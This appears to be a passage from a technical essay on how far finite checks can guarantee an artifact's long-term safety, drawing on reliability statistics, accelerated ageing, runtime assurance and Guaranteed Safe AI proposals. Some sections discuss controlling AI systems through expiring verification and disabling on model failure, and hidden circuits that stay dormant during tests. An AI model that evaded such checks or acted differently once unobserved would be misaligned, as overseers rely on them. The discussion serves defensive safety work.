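All these bounds assume that the model describes the noise correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for doubt about the model. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then people should believe that the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least:

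*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With ε = 0.0001 and one step per hour, the figures are:

| Steps | Time covered | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 6 weeks | 90% |
| 10,000 | about 14 months | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 11.4 years | less than 0.01% |

This formula resembles the earlier one for noise, but it sets a lower limit on confidence, whereas the earlier one set an upper limit on survival. So a figure below 0.01 per cent means that the proof no longer provides any useful assurance, not that the artifact will almost certainly fail.

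The formula also requires ε to be the chance of a new error given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the chance of an error at each step considered separately, the safe minimum is 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 10,000 steps.

A missing mechanism invalidates the calculation because the same error then affects every step. Suppose the reaction between chlorine and the liner's polymer has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the water over the limit in year five, but the model omits this reaction. Its predictions match the measurements for the first four years, so an engineer might conclude that ε is tiny. Nothing in those four years of agreement would reveal the risk in year five.

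The formula can also understate confidence. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is wrong at every step, and otherwise it is right at every step, confidence in it is 95 per cent however many steps the proof covers. Treating the errors as independent from step to step would give 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent, after thirty steps.

It is better to keep the two kinds of error apart. If p is the chance that the model lacks a mechanism that matters within the horizon, and ε is the chance per step of any other error, the minimum confidence is:

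*(1 − p)(1 − ε)ⁿ*

More careful measurements may reduce ε, but a finer simulation of the same equations leaves p where it was.

### Trusting a simulation outside its tested range

A thirty-year simulation of a new material must go beyond the data, since nobody has thirty years of measurements. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) set out when this is reasonable in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*. They start from the fact that most physical models combine well-established laws, such as conservation of mass and energy, with approximations fitted to data, such as a formula for how fast a substance moves through a polymer.

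The model should extrapolate from established laws and use each fitted part only within the range where it was calibrated and tested. It can still sometimes predict new situations, because the range that matters for a fitted part may differ from the range that matters for the whole. For example, a building may be larger than any that engineers have tested, while the strain and temperature at each point in its steel remain within familiar limits.

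Their worked example is a weight on a spring, slowed by a damper. The modeller has measurements for weights of mass 1 and mass 2, each released from position 4, and wants to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5 released from the same place. Newton's second law still applies to the heavier weight. The assumption about the damper is weaker. The model treats its resistance as constant, but the fluid inside warms up in use and probably resists motion differently when warm.

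Temperature is what matters for the damper, and mass 5 would not give it more heat to absorb than it had in the tests, because the stretched spring stores the same energy whatever the mass. In the test with mass 1, the swings had shrunk from 4 to about 0.1 by the last measurement, so the damper had already absorbed nearly all of that energy. Releasing mass 2 from position 8 would put four times as much energy into the spring and could heat the damper beyond anything in the tests, even though it seems a smaller change than raising the mass to 5.

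Oliver and colleagues also advise modellers to put the uncertainty in the damping itself, so that it carries through to both the measured positions and the speed of a different weight. An error bar on the measured positions alone would not show how uncertain that speed is. The model must then pass a check that the measurements are plausible outcomes, given all its uncertainties.

Once the model passes that check, the modeller must also find out what the prediction is sensitive to, and whether the tests were sensitive to the same things. Suppose the liner's thirty-year safety depends mainly on how fast the additive moves through old, chlorinated polymer. Excellent agreement with a thousand samples of new polymer would then be almost irrelevant. A few pieces of twenty-year-old liner from another tank would be far more useful, even if the measurements were rougher.

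Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when a proof depends on the laws of physics, the specification should also require proof that the system never leaves the range in which those laws are known to be accurate. A designer could do the same for parts of the model that are fitted to data, such as by requiring proof that the tank stays below the highest temperature used in the leaching tests. That proof would need a model of the roof and the weather as well as the liner.

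None of this reliably reveals a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Oliver and colleagues concede that their process cannot detect a missing mechanism if the prediction depends on it but the tests do not. They particularly value experiments with the complete system, which are expensive and hard to control but can expose surprises that tests of separate parts would miss. If the mechanism is slow, even the complete system may have to run for years before its effects appear.

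### A cautious model need not be exact

Just as a proof can cover a whole range of temperatures, it can cover a range of leaching rates. Suppose tests show that the liner never releases more than 1.25 per cent of its remaining additive in a day, at any temperature the tank can reach. The modeller can replace the fixed rate of 1 per cent with "anything from 0 to 1.25 per cent, varying from day to day in any pattern". If the water is at its limit of 1 and the liner holds the maximum of 40, the next day's concentration is at most:

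*0.5 × 1 + 0.0125 × 40 = 1.0*

So the invariant still holds for all time, although nobody knows the exact rate on any day.

A cautious model has to include slow release rates as well as fast ones. If it uses only 1.25 per cent a day as its pessimistic estimate, the modelled liner has just 0.4 units of additive left after a year. A real liner that released 0.5 per cent a day would still have 6.4 units, so the model would understate how much could escape in a hot second summer.

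Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same treatment for people, whose behaviour no understandable model can predict accurately. The model would list the things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For example, the proof might have to cover a maintenance crew using any of six detergents, in any order and any number of times.

A cautious model can make it impossible to prove that a safe design is safe. If the leaching band had to extend to 2 per cent a day, the model would allow a concentration of about 1.45, and no proof of safety could exist, even though the real liner might never come near that figure.

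Some critics say that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong point, since engineers can challenge a leaching rate only if it is written down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. That may be true of deliberate plots, but it helps little with accidents such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

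Even a wide range of leaching rates does not cover a reaction that creates more additive. A modeller could allow for unknown reactions by assuming only that the liner cannot release more material than it contains. But for a 20-kilogram liner in a 10,000-litre tank, that assumption allows up to two grams per litre, two million times the limit.

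## What does a clean test record say about later years?

A real tank liner undergoes every reaction its chemistry allows, including any that a model leaves out. But a test of the liner can reveal only the failures that happen during the test. If nothing fails, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for that period. To extend the limit to later years, the engineer has to assume something about how the risk changes with age or use other evidence.

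### The rule of three

Suppose the water company installs 300 liners and none fails in the first year. The simplest estimate of the first-year failure rate is zero, which is probably too low. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be without making this result surprising.

Let p be the chance that a liner fails in its first year, and suppose that the liners fail independently of one another. The chance that all n of them survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

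*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.) For 300 liners the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If p were any higher, a year without failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so the company can say with "95 per cent confidence" that p is at most 1 per cent. The probability that p is below 1 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the liners seemed before the test.

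The calculation relies heavily on the liners being independent trials. If all 300 came from one batch of polymer and hold water from the same mild source, they provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. In the extreme case, if every liner had a flaw in its recipe that took exactly five years to show, all of them would pass the first year, whether the test covered 300 liners or 300,000.

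### One record, several futures

The hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time for an item that has survived so far, can change as the item ages. Adding it up from the start gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the share of items that fail by time t is:

*1 − e^(−H(t))*

A first-year failure rate of 1 per cent corresponds to H(1) ≈ 0.01. The test puts a limit on this number but gives no information about how H grows afterwards. Reliability engineers often assume that it grows as a power of time, which is known as a Weibull model. The table shows what different powers imply for liners that are exactly at the 1 per cent limit:

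| Cumulative hazard grows with | Hazard rate | Failed within 5 years | Failed within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of time | falls | 2% | 4% |
| time | constant | 5% | 18% |
| the square of time | rises | 22% | 98% |
| the cube of time | rises faster | 72% | more than 99.99% |

In all four rows, the chance that 300 liners get through the first year without a failure is 4.9 per cent, so this record gives no statistical basis for choosing between them.

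Knowing why items fail can help predict how the hazard rate will change. The rate falls if most failures come from manufacturing defects, because defective items tend to fail early and leave the sound ones behind. It is roughly constant if failures come from accidents that can happen at any age, such as dropping a ladder. It rises if they come from corrosion, fatigue or the slow loss of a stabiliser. Many products go through all three phases, and engineers call the graph of this pattern a bathtub curve. A one-year test covers the beginning of the curve, where the hazard rate may be falling, so even a test with a few failures could suggest a trend that later reverses.

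Testing more liners is a good substitute for testing them longer only if the hazard rate doesn't rise. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of liners fail within 20 years. If the hazard rate is constant, about 6,000 liners that survive one year would be enough. If the cumulative hazard grows with the cube of time, the company would need about 2.4 million. Testing 300 liners for the full 20 years would work in either case, but the company would have to wait 20 years for the result.

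A clean test of intermediate length greatly narrows the gap. If the 300 liners last ten years without a failure, the limit on failures within 20 years is 2 per cent with a constant hazard rate and 8 per cent with the cubic one.

### Requirements that no test can confirm

Some safety requirements are too strict to test even if the hazard rate never changes. In civil aviation, a critical system is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still allows about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

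They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no information about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

So after 1,000 clean hours the system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The liners' first year provided 300 liner-years of experience, and keeping them for another 20 years would add 6,000. By the same formula, the chance that none of them fails in those 20 years is 300 / 6,300, or just under 5 per cent.

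Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. These figures assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changed during a flight, testers would have to measure it separately at each stage, which would take even longer.

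Adding a backup does not avoid the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, so the real figure might be once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal the difference. The company would face the same difficulty if it put a filter behind the liner and multiplied the two failure rates, since a heatwave might make both fail.

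Evidence from real software suggests that many faults surface very rarely. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 for nine IBM products. Adams sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to surface in use. In every product, about a third of the faults belonged to the rarest class, in which each fault surfaces about once in 5,000 years. At most about 1 per cent belonged to the most frequent class, in which each fault surfaces about once in 19 months.

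One such fault hardly matters to someone with one computer. But a program with 500 of them would fail about once in ten years, and if 5,000 customers use the program, each fault will cause a failure for one of them about once a year. Testing is also an inefficient way to find these faults because those that cause frequent failures appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood describes, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took almost twelve times as much testing.

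Repairs complicate the record further because they can introduce new faults. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the time it has run without failure since the last repair. The same rule makes sense for materials. If the company changes the liner's stabiliser in year three, the years before the change should not count towards the new liner's record.

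### Starting with evidence that the design is sound

If testing can't support a long-run claim by itself, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proposes starting with the probability that a design has no relevant fault. A program without such a fault will never fail because of one, however long it runs. So if a design has a 90 per cent probability of being fault-free, it has at least a 90 per cent probability of never failing in this way. Unlike the forecasts above, this minimum does not decline with time.

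Suppose that the company has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent probability that its liner is sound, meaning that it will never fail. If the liner is flawed, each one fails with probability q per year. After 300 liner-years without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives:

*P(sound) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)³⁰⁰)*

If q is 1 per cent, the clean year raises the probability that the design is sound from 90 to 99.5 per cent. The chance that all 300 liners last another 20 years is then also about 99.5 per cent, since a flawed design would almost certainly produce a failure in that time.

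But nobody measured q. If it is 0.05 per cent, even a flawed design had an 86 per cent chance of passing the test, so the clean year raises the probability that the design is sound only to about 91 per cent. Over the next 6,000 liner-years, a flawed design has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Taking into account that the design may be sound or flawed, the chance of no failures over that period is about 92 per cent.

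That is almost exactly the lowest figure that any value of q can produce. If q were much higher, the test would probably have exposed the flaw, and if it were much lower, the flaw might not show in 20 years either. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that an assessor who knows only the probability of soundness can always find this worst case and use it instead of guessing q. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains the general method, called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor updates every set of starting beliefs consistent with the evidence and then reports the worst result.

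A guess that looks cautious can still be misleading. An assessor might assume that if the liner is flawed, every value of q from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, which seems pessimistic because a flawed liner would then have an average failure rate of 50 per cent a year. But flaws that severe are easy to find, so a clean year would almost rule them out, and the calculated chance of 20 more years without a failure would be 99.96 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the worst case.

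The original 90 per cent is the assumption most open to challenge. In the worst case, the test adds only about 2 percentage points to it. If the company had started with a 50 per cent probability of soundness, the chance of 20 further years without a failure would be only 56 per cent after the same clean year.

A company could try to justify the 90 per cent from its past successes. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a design method. After n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is:

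*(n + 1) / (n + 2)*

Eight successes in eight attempts would therefore give 90 per cent. But each of those eight liners would need to have been in service long enough to show that it was sound, and the new liner would have to resemble them. A liner that an AI system picked from thousands of candidates because it was unusually cheap might not resemble them. Strigini and Povyakalo also concede that no one can be certain that even an old and successful product has no faults.

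Developers have badly misjudged expensive, carefully checked systems. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same researchers, adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong assessments made before operation can be.

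A proof that covers all time, such as proof of an invariant, would be stronger evidence of soundness than a list of past successes, but only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate.

The example also assumes that q stays the same every year. If the flaw takes five years to show, every flawed liner passes the first year, so the company learns nothing from the test and the probability of soundness stays at exactly 90 per cent. The long-run minimum still holds. But a single failure would reduce the probability of soundness to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after it fails and look for the cause.

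### Extending confidence in stages

A company doesn't have to establish twenty years of safety before it installs the first liner. It could install a few, wait, and use the clean record to justify installing more. Bishop and colleagues work out how far each period without a mishap can justify the next. The table gives the probability of soundness that an assessor needs at the start, using the worst-case method:

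| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

An assessor who starts at 92 per cent can therefore be 95 per cent confident of five times as much further operation as the system has already completed. One who starts at 50 per cent can be that confident only for a period one fifth as long as the record. Bishop and colleagues write that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". To forecast far beyond the record, an assessor must start out almost as confident as they want to end up.

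"Operation" here means the total for all copies, so a growing fleet reaches the limit of what its record supports sooner. If a clean record supports five times as much further operation as it covers, one clean year supports five more years for a fixed fleet, but only about 1.45 more years if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. If the factory quadruples its output after five years, the period that the record supports falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to return to 7.2.

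Aircraft certification may already work like this in practice. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type might make about a thousand test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million by then. A thousand flights can't support a claim about 62 million, but together with other assurance they may support one about the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

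Driverless cars show why developers want a method like this. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars are as safe as the average American driver. The rule of three gives a similar figure, since American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. If the developer were already 90 per cent confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles would be enough. Either distance is hard to cover before the cars go on sale.

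The confidence level applies to one stage at a time. If half of all designs of some type have a flaw that will eventually show, half will fail at some point in service, even if regulators have 95 per cent confidence in each stage when they approve it. The people who live with the artifact during the early stages also bear a risk for which there is hardly any operating record, so the case for approving the first stage depends almost entirely on evidence from before it began.

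Staging is least reliable for artifacts that wear out. Bishop and colleagues assume that the probability of failure is the same in the future as in the past, and say that this holds only if neither the system nor its use changes. A fleet's record can also look much more mature than it is, because the total liner-years grow every month but come almost entirely from young liners. If the company installs liners at a steady rate for five years, only 4 per cent of the liner-years will come from liners in their fifth year.

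A clean record is also weaker evidence once conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an autonomous vehicle has passed 200 test scenarios in a new environment. The conservative confidence in its safety there is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment raises this to 89.9 per cent, but more of them would add very little, because the assumptions that link the two environments then limit the confidence.

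More clean runs can even reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this can happen if the runs may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, because a long series of successes might then mean that the runs were repeating one another in a system that is not quite good enough. Analyses that assume independence can still be useful. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds cases where the assumption gives almost the same answer as the cautious method.

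### Using heat to speed up ageing

Engineers who can't wait twenty years often try to age the artifact faster. Most chemical reactions speed up with temperature, and the Arrhenius formula describes by how much:

*rate = A × e^(−Eₐ / kT)*

T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome, and A is a constant for that reaction. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in use removes A and leaves the acceleration factor:

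*exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]*

Suppose that a manufacturer runs computer chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C (398 K), and customers will use them at 55 °C (328 K). How much ordinary use this represents depends on the activation energy:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 55 °C that the test represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
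| 1.0 eV | about 500 | 57 years |

If the manufacturer tests 300 chips, none fails and the activation energy of 0.7 eV is correct, the rule of three limits failures to 1 per cent over 8.9 years of use. The manufacturer doesn't need to know how the hazard rate changes during those years, because the heating has already aged the chips by that much. This is a great improvement on the one-year liner test, but the limit holds only if every important failure mechanism has an activation energy of at least 0.7 eV. An error of 0.1 eV changes the 8.9 years by a factor of almost two.

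The water company could run a similar test at a lower temperature. A year at 60 °C would represent about 28 years at 20 °C for a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, but less than 7 years for one with an activation energy of 0.4 eV. So the same test might cover nearly all of the liner's planned life or less than a quarter of it.

Testing at high temperature can hide the failure that would happen first in normal use. A hypothetical chip can be destroyed by either of two reactions, one with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the other with 0.4 eV. At 125 °C, the first takes 2,000 hours and the second would take 3,000, so engineers who run the test until the chips fail will see only the first. From that result, they will calculate a life of 17.7 years at 55 °C. But the 0.4 eV reaction slows down much less at the lower temperature and will destroy the chip after 4.1 years. A hot, dry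 oven can also drive off the moisture that causes corrosion in normal use.

A harsh test can also cause failures that would not occur in use. A plastic that softens at 100 °C will sag in a test at 125 °C, although it would never sag in a cool tank. The designer might then reject a good material or add an unnecessary stiffener. A material that passes a harsh test can still fail in milder conditions. Alloy 600, for example, survived boiling magnesium chloride but later cracked in hot, clean water.

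Testing at several temperatures helps catch such errors. If a single reaction causes the failures, a graph of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/T should be a straight line. A bend suggests that a different process has taken over. Engineers can also cut open the failed samples and compare the damage with that in parts that have aged in service. Neither check rules out a change of process at temperatures below the coolest test, where the artifact will be used.

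Accelerating a software test means supplying inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that normally receives one input a day could meet the aviation requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, so its tests would run no faster than real time and would take more than a million years.

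### Survival curves in medicine

Health services often have to decide whether to pay for a new cancer drug while many patients in the trial are still alive. Analysts therefore estimate long-term survival by fitting a curve to the deaths so far and extending it. Longer follow-up later shows how accurate the estimate was.

Ipilimumab, which helps the immune system to attack advanced melanoma, shows how large the error can be. In 2015 Dirk Schadendorf and colleagues pooled the records of 1,861 patients who had taken it. Median survival was 11.4 months. An analyst who assumed a constant hazard rate and knew only this median would have projected:

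*share alive after t months = 0.5^(t / 11.4)*

This projection gives 11 per cent of patients alive after three years and less than 0.1 per cent after ten. In the pooled records, 22 per cent were alive after three years, twice the projected share. The survival curve then became nearly flat, with follow-up of up to ten years, so about one patient in five appeared to be surviving long term. The later part of the curve is less certain, because Schadendorf's group had at least three years of follow-up for only 254 patients.

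The projection was too pessimistic because many of the patients whom the drug did not help died early, leaving a group with a much lower hazard rate. An artificial hip can produce the opposite error. It may work well for years before wear loosens it, so a curve fitted to the early years would predict too few replacements.

Even a poor survival projection is based on hundreds of observed deaths. The water company has no failures to fit a curve to, so it has to base the shape of its forecast on chemistry, heated samples or older liners.

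## Can an artifact be kept from outlasting its check?

If nobody can extend a check to cover an artifact's whole life, its owner can try to shorten that life. A water company with a one-year certificate for its tank liners could take each liner out within a year. This works only if somebody can end the artifact's activity in time and whatever remains afterwards is harmless.

### Permission that expires

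Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting AI systems run only until their next verification is due, and they expect shorter periods to be easier to verify. For example, a proof about the next hour of an electricity grid can start from the grid's measured state and the weather forecast, while a proof about the next thirty years has to allow for power stations not yet built.

They would also monitor the system while it runs and disable it if there are signs that the world model is wrong. An expiry date alone does not protect against conditions that change before that date. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated for particular conditions. If visibility gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable, the vehicle has to detect the change and assess how it affects safety.

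Work on simulating cells gives some support to Andrew Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, even though the cell had an unusually small genome.

Ammann defends short guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but says that a shorter period leaves less time to produce the next proof, even though it makes each proof easier. She thinks the approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what individual people do.

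Frequent renewal also requires stricter proofs. Suppose an operator wants to keep the risk of harm below 1 per cent a year. With annual renewal, each proof has to show that the risk is below that limit. With hourly renewal there are 8,760 periods a year, so each proof has to show that the risk for its hour is below about one in 876,000.

### Keeping a way back

Ammann also cites the "black-box simplex" architecture, which can keep a system safe for a long time using short checks. In her description, an advanced controller runs the system while a more conservative one stands by. Each check tests whether, over the next two steps or so, the system will stay in states from which the conservative controller could still recover. If not, the conservative controller takes over, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

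The original design trusts neither controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, rely on a "decision module" that works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that are meant to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is "permanently safe", the module stores it and the system carries out the first command.
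4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the sequence already in store.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the system does no harm while carrying them out and then repeating the last one forever. For a car, the commands might be to steer to the side of the road and stop.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system never does harm if it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module accepts only such sequences. The proof is by induction. At every step, the module either keeps what is left of a safe sequence or replaces it with another safe one, so a safe way out always exists, even if both controllers produce nonsense.

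The simulation has to be short, so the "for ever" part needs a separate argument. In one test, simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module simulated about a dozen steps and then checked that the straight paths ahead of the robots did not cross. The last command was to stop accelerating, so the robots would stay on those paths and never meet. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

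A second test used simulated F-16 aircraft and neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when the networks were used alone. With the decision module, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500.

These results depend on the model of the aircraft. The initial backup plan was for every aircraft to circle forever, which counts as permanently safe because the model omits fuel. A real F-16 would have to land within hours. Mehmood and colleagues say that circling gives people time to intervene, which describes its effect more realistically.

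The same approach can limit how fast a company spreads an artifact. Before each new installation, the company would ask whether, if it stopped now, it could still remove every artifact before its certificate expires. Suppose it installs 1,000 liners a month but can remove only 500 a month, and each liner has a one-year certificate. It has to stop installing after six months, when it has 6,000 liners. Removing them will take a year, so the newest will come out just as its certificate expires. If the company waits until a problem appears in month ten, it won't be able to remove them all in time.

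### Ending in a safe state

A plan can contain no harm and still leave a system where harm is unavoidable. This is a familiar problem in model predictive control, a method in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 25 metres away, and its controller plans one second ahead. The plan contains no collision, because the vehicle covers only 20 metres in that second. But if the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable.

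The standard remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). If such a plan exists now, another will exist at the next step, because the controller can keep the rest of the old plan and add one step that stays inside the safe set. By induction, the controller will always have a safe plan if its model is right.

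According to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023), computing one of these safe sets for a nonlinear system is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Engineers can use a resting state instead, but the controller may then be able to find a plan in far fewer situations. The vehicle in the example could never travel faster than 5 metres a second, because it would have to be able to stop within its one-second plan. To travel at 20 metres a second, it would have to plan at least four seconds ahead.

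Some engineers leave out the terminal constraint. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), for example, deals with robots that can perceive only part of their surroundings. Guaranteeing safety for all time would need strong assumptions about what lies beyond the sensors' range, so the paper claims safety only for the planning period.

A certificate for an artifact could include a terminal constraint too. Let S be a set of harmless states that the artifact cannot leave once it has entered. The certificate would then prove two things:

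*for every e in E and every t with 0 ≤ t ≤ T: not H(x(t, e))*

*for every e in E: x(T, e) is in S*

Together these rule out harm at any time under the conditions in E. The second line still needs an invariant, but finding one may be much easier for an artifact that has stopped working than for one in use. In practice, the artifact has to be inert, decayed or safely retrieved by T.

Dissolving surgical stitches are good candidates for being kept from outlasting their check, because the patient needs them only until the wound heals. But a tank liner that decayed within its one-year check would be useless for most of the thirty years the company wants it to last.

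Decay also has to end in something harmless. Some per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of very stable industrial chemicals, do break down, but Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* that the products are themselves extremely stable. Under a certificate that covered only the original substance, its disappearance would count as a success.

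Retrieval has a similar weakness, because a retrieved liner can still leach in a landfill, and burning it produces gases and ash. Either the certificate has to cover disposal, or the company needs a second certificate for it. A switched-off device is also not yet in a safe terminal state if someone else can switch it back on.

### Restarting before the tested time runs out

Some artifacts have to keep working, but their owners can return them to a tested starting condition. In 2011 the computer scientists Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed this as a defence against malicious hardware. A supplier might sell a chip with a hidden circuit that stays inactive during testing and activates only after the chip has run for a long time. If the owner always restarts the chip before it has run for longer than the tests did, a circuit that counts time from the last restart never activates.

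Suppose a certificate covers every starting state in a set I for a time T. If the owner restarts the system at least once every T, and each restart is harmless and returns the system to a state in I, the certificate covers every period between restarts. For example, restarting a Patriot battery before its clock had run for 20 hours would have kept the timing error within bounds.

But a restart may not reset everything. Data in permanent memory and physical wear both survive it. A hidden circuit could also take the time from an outside clock, or wait for a particular input instead of counting. The water company can reset the concentration in the water to zero by draining and refilling a tank, but the additive stays in the liner. A liner that would first exceed its limit on day 366 will still begin to release too much at about that time.

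*Bomberman*, a defence from 2021, looks for time-triggered malicious circuits in a chip's design, since nobody can patch the hardware once it exists. It does not try to find every kind of malicious circuit. Ruling out the time-triggered ones is meant to force attackers to use larger circuits, which other methods can detect.

### Screening for what lasts

When part of an artifact is bound to escape, it may be easier to limit how long that part lasts than to predict everything it could do. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, includes tests for persistence. A substance counts as persistent if its half-life, the time in which half of it degrades, is more than 40 days in fresh water, 60 days in seawater or 120 days in soil, among other criteria.

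A limit on half-life makes a finite check far more informative. If a substance enters the environment at a constant rate and has half-life h, its level after time t, as a share of the level it will eventually reach, is:

*1 − 0.5^(t / h)*

For a one-year check this gives:

| Half-life | Share of the eventual level reached within one year |
|---|---|
| 40 days | 99.8% |
| 180 days | 75% |
| 2,000 days | 12% |

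If the half-life is 40 days, the level nearly reaches its maximum before the check ends, but if it is 2,000 days, the level will rise more than eightfold afterwards. For the level to reach 99.9 per cent of its eventual value during the check, the half-life can be at most about a tenth of the check's length, T.

Cousins and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple model of the world's air, surface ocean and soil. Chemicals with a half-life of two days reached 99.9 per cent of their eventual level in 20 days. Those with a half-life of 2,000 days took 33 to 48.5 years. (The formula gives about 55 years, but the model also includes losses to places such as the deep ocean.) In another run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The level of the long-lived chemical kept rising for four and a half years after emissions peaked.

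They conclude that high persistence should be enough reason to regulate a chemical, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. Their main argument is that the number of possible effects is infinite, so no list of tests can cover them all. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock concluded that chlorofluorocarbons in the air posed "no conceivable hazard", a year before Molina and Rowland worked out the danger to ozone. A rule based on persistence could have restricted these chemicals without anyone foreseeing that danger. Cousins, Dewitt and colleagues (2020) extend the argument to PFAS as a class in *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management*.

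One objection is that durable things, such as bridges, are often useful and safe. Cousins and colleagues quote an internal document from the 1980s in which 3M described stability as one of the most desirable properties of its fluorochemicals. Their proposal covers only organic chemicals, so it excludes concrete, sand and metals. It also allows essential uses that have no feasible alternative, with measures to limit emissions.

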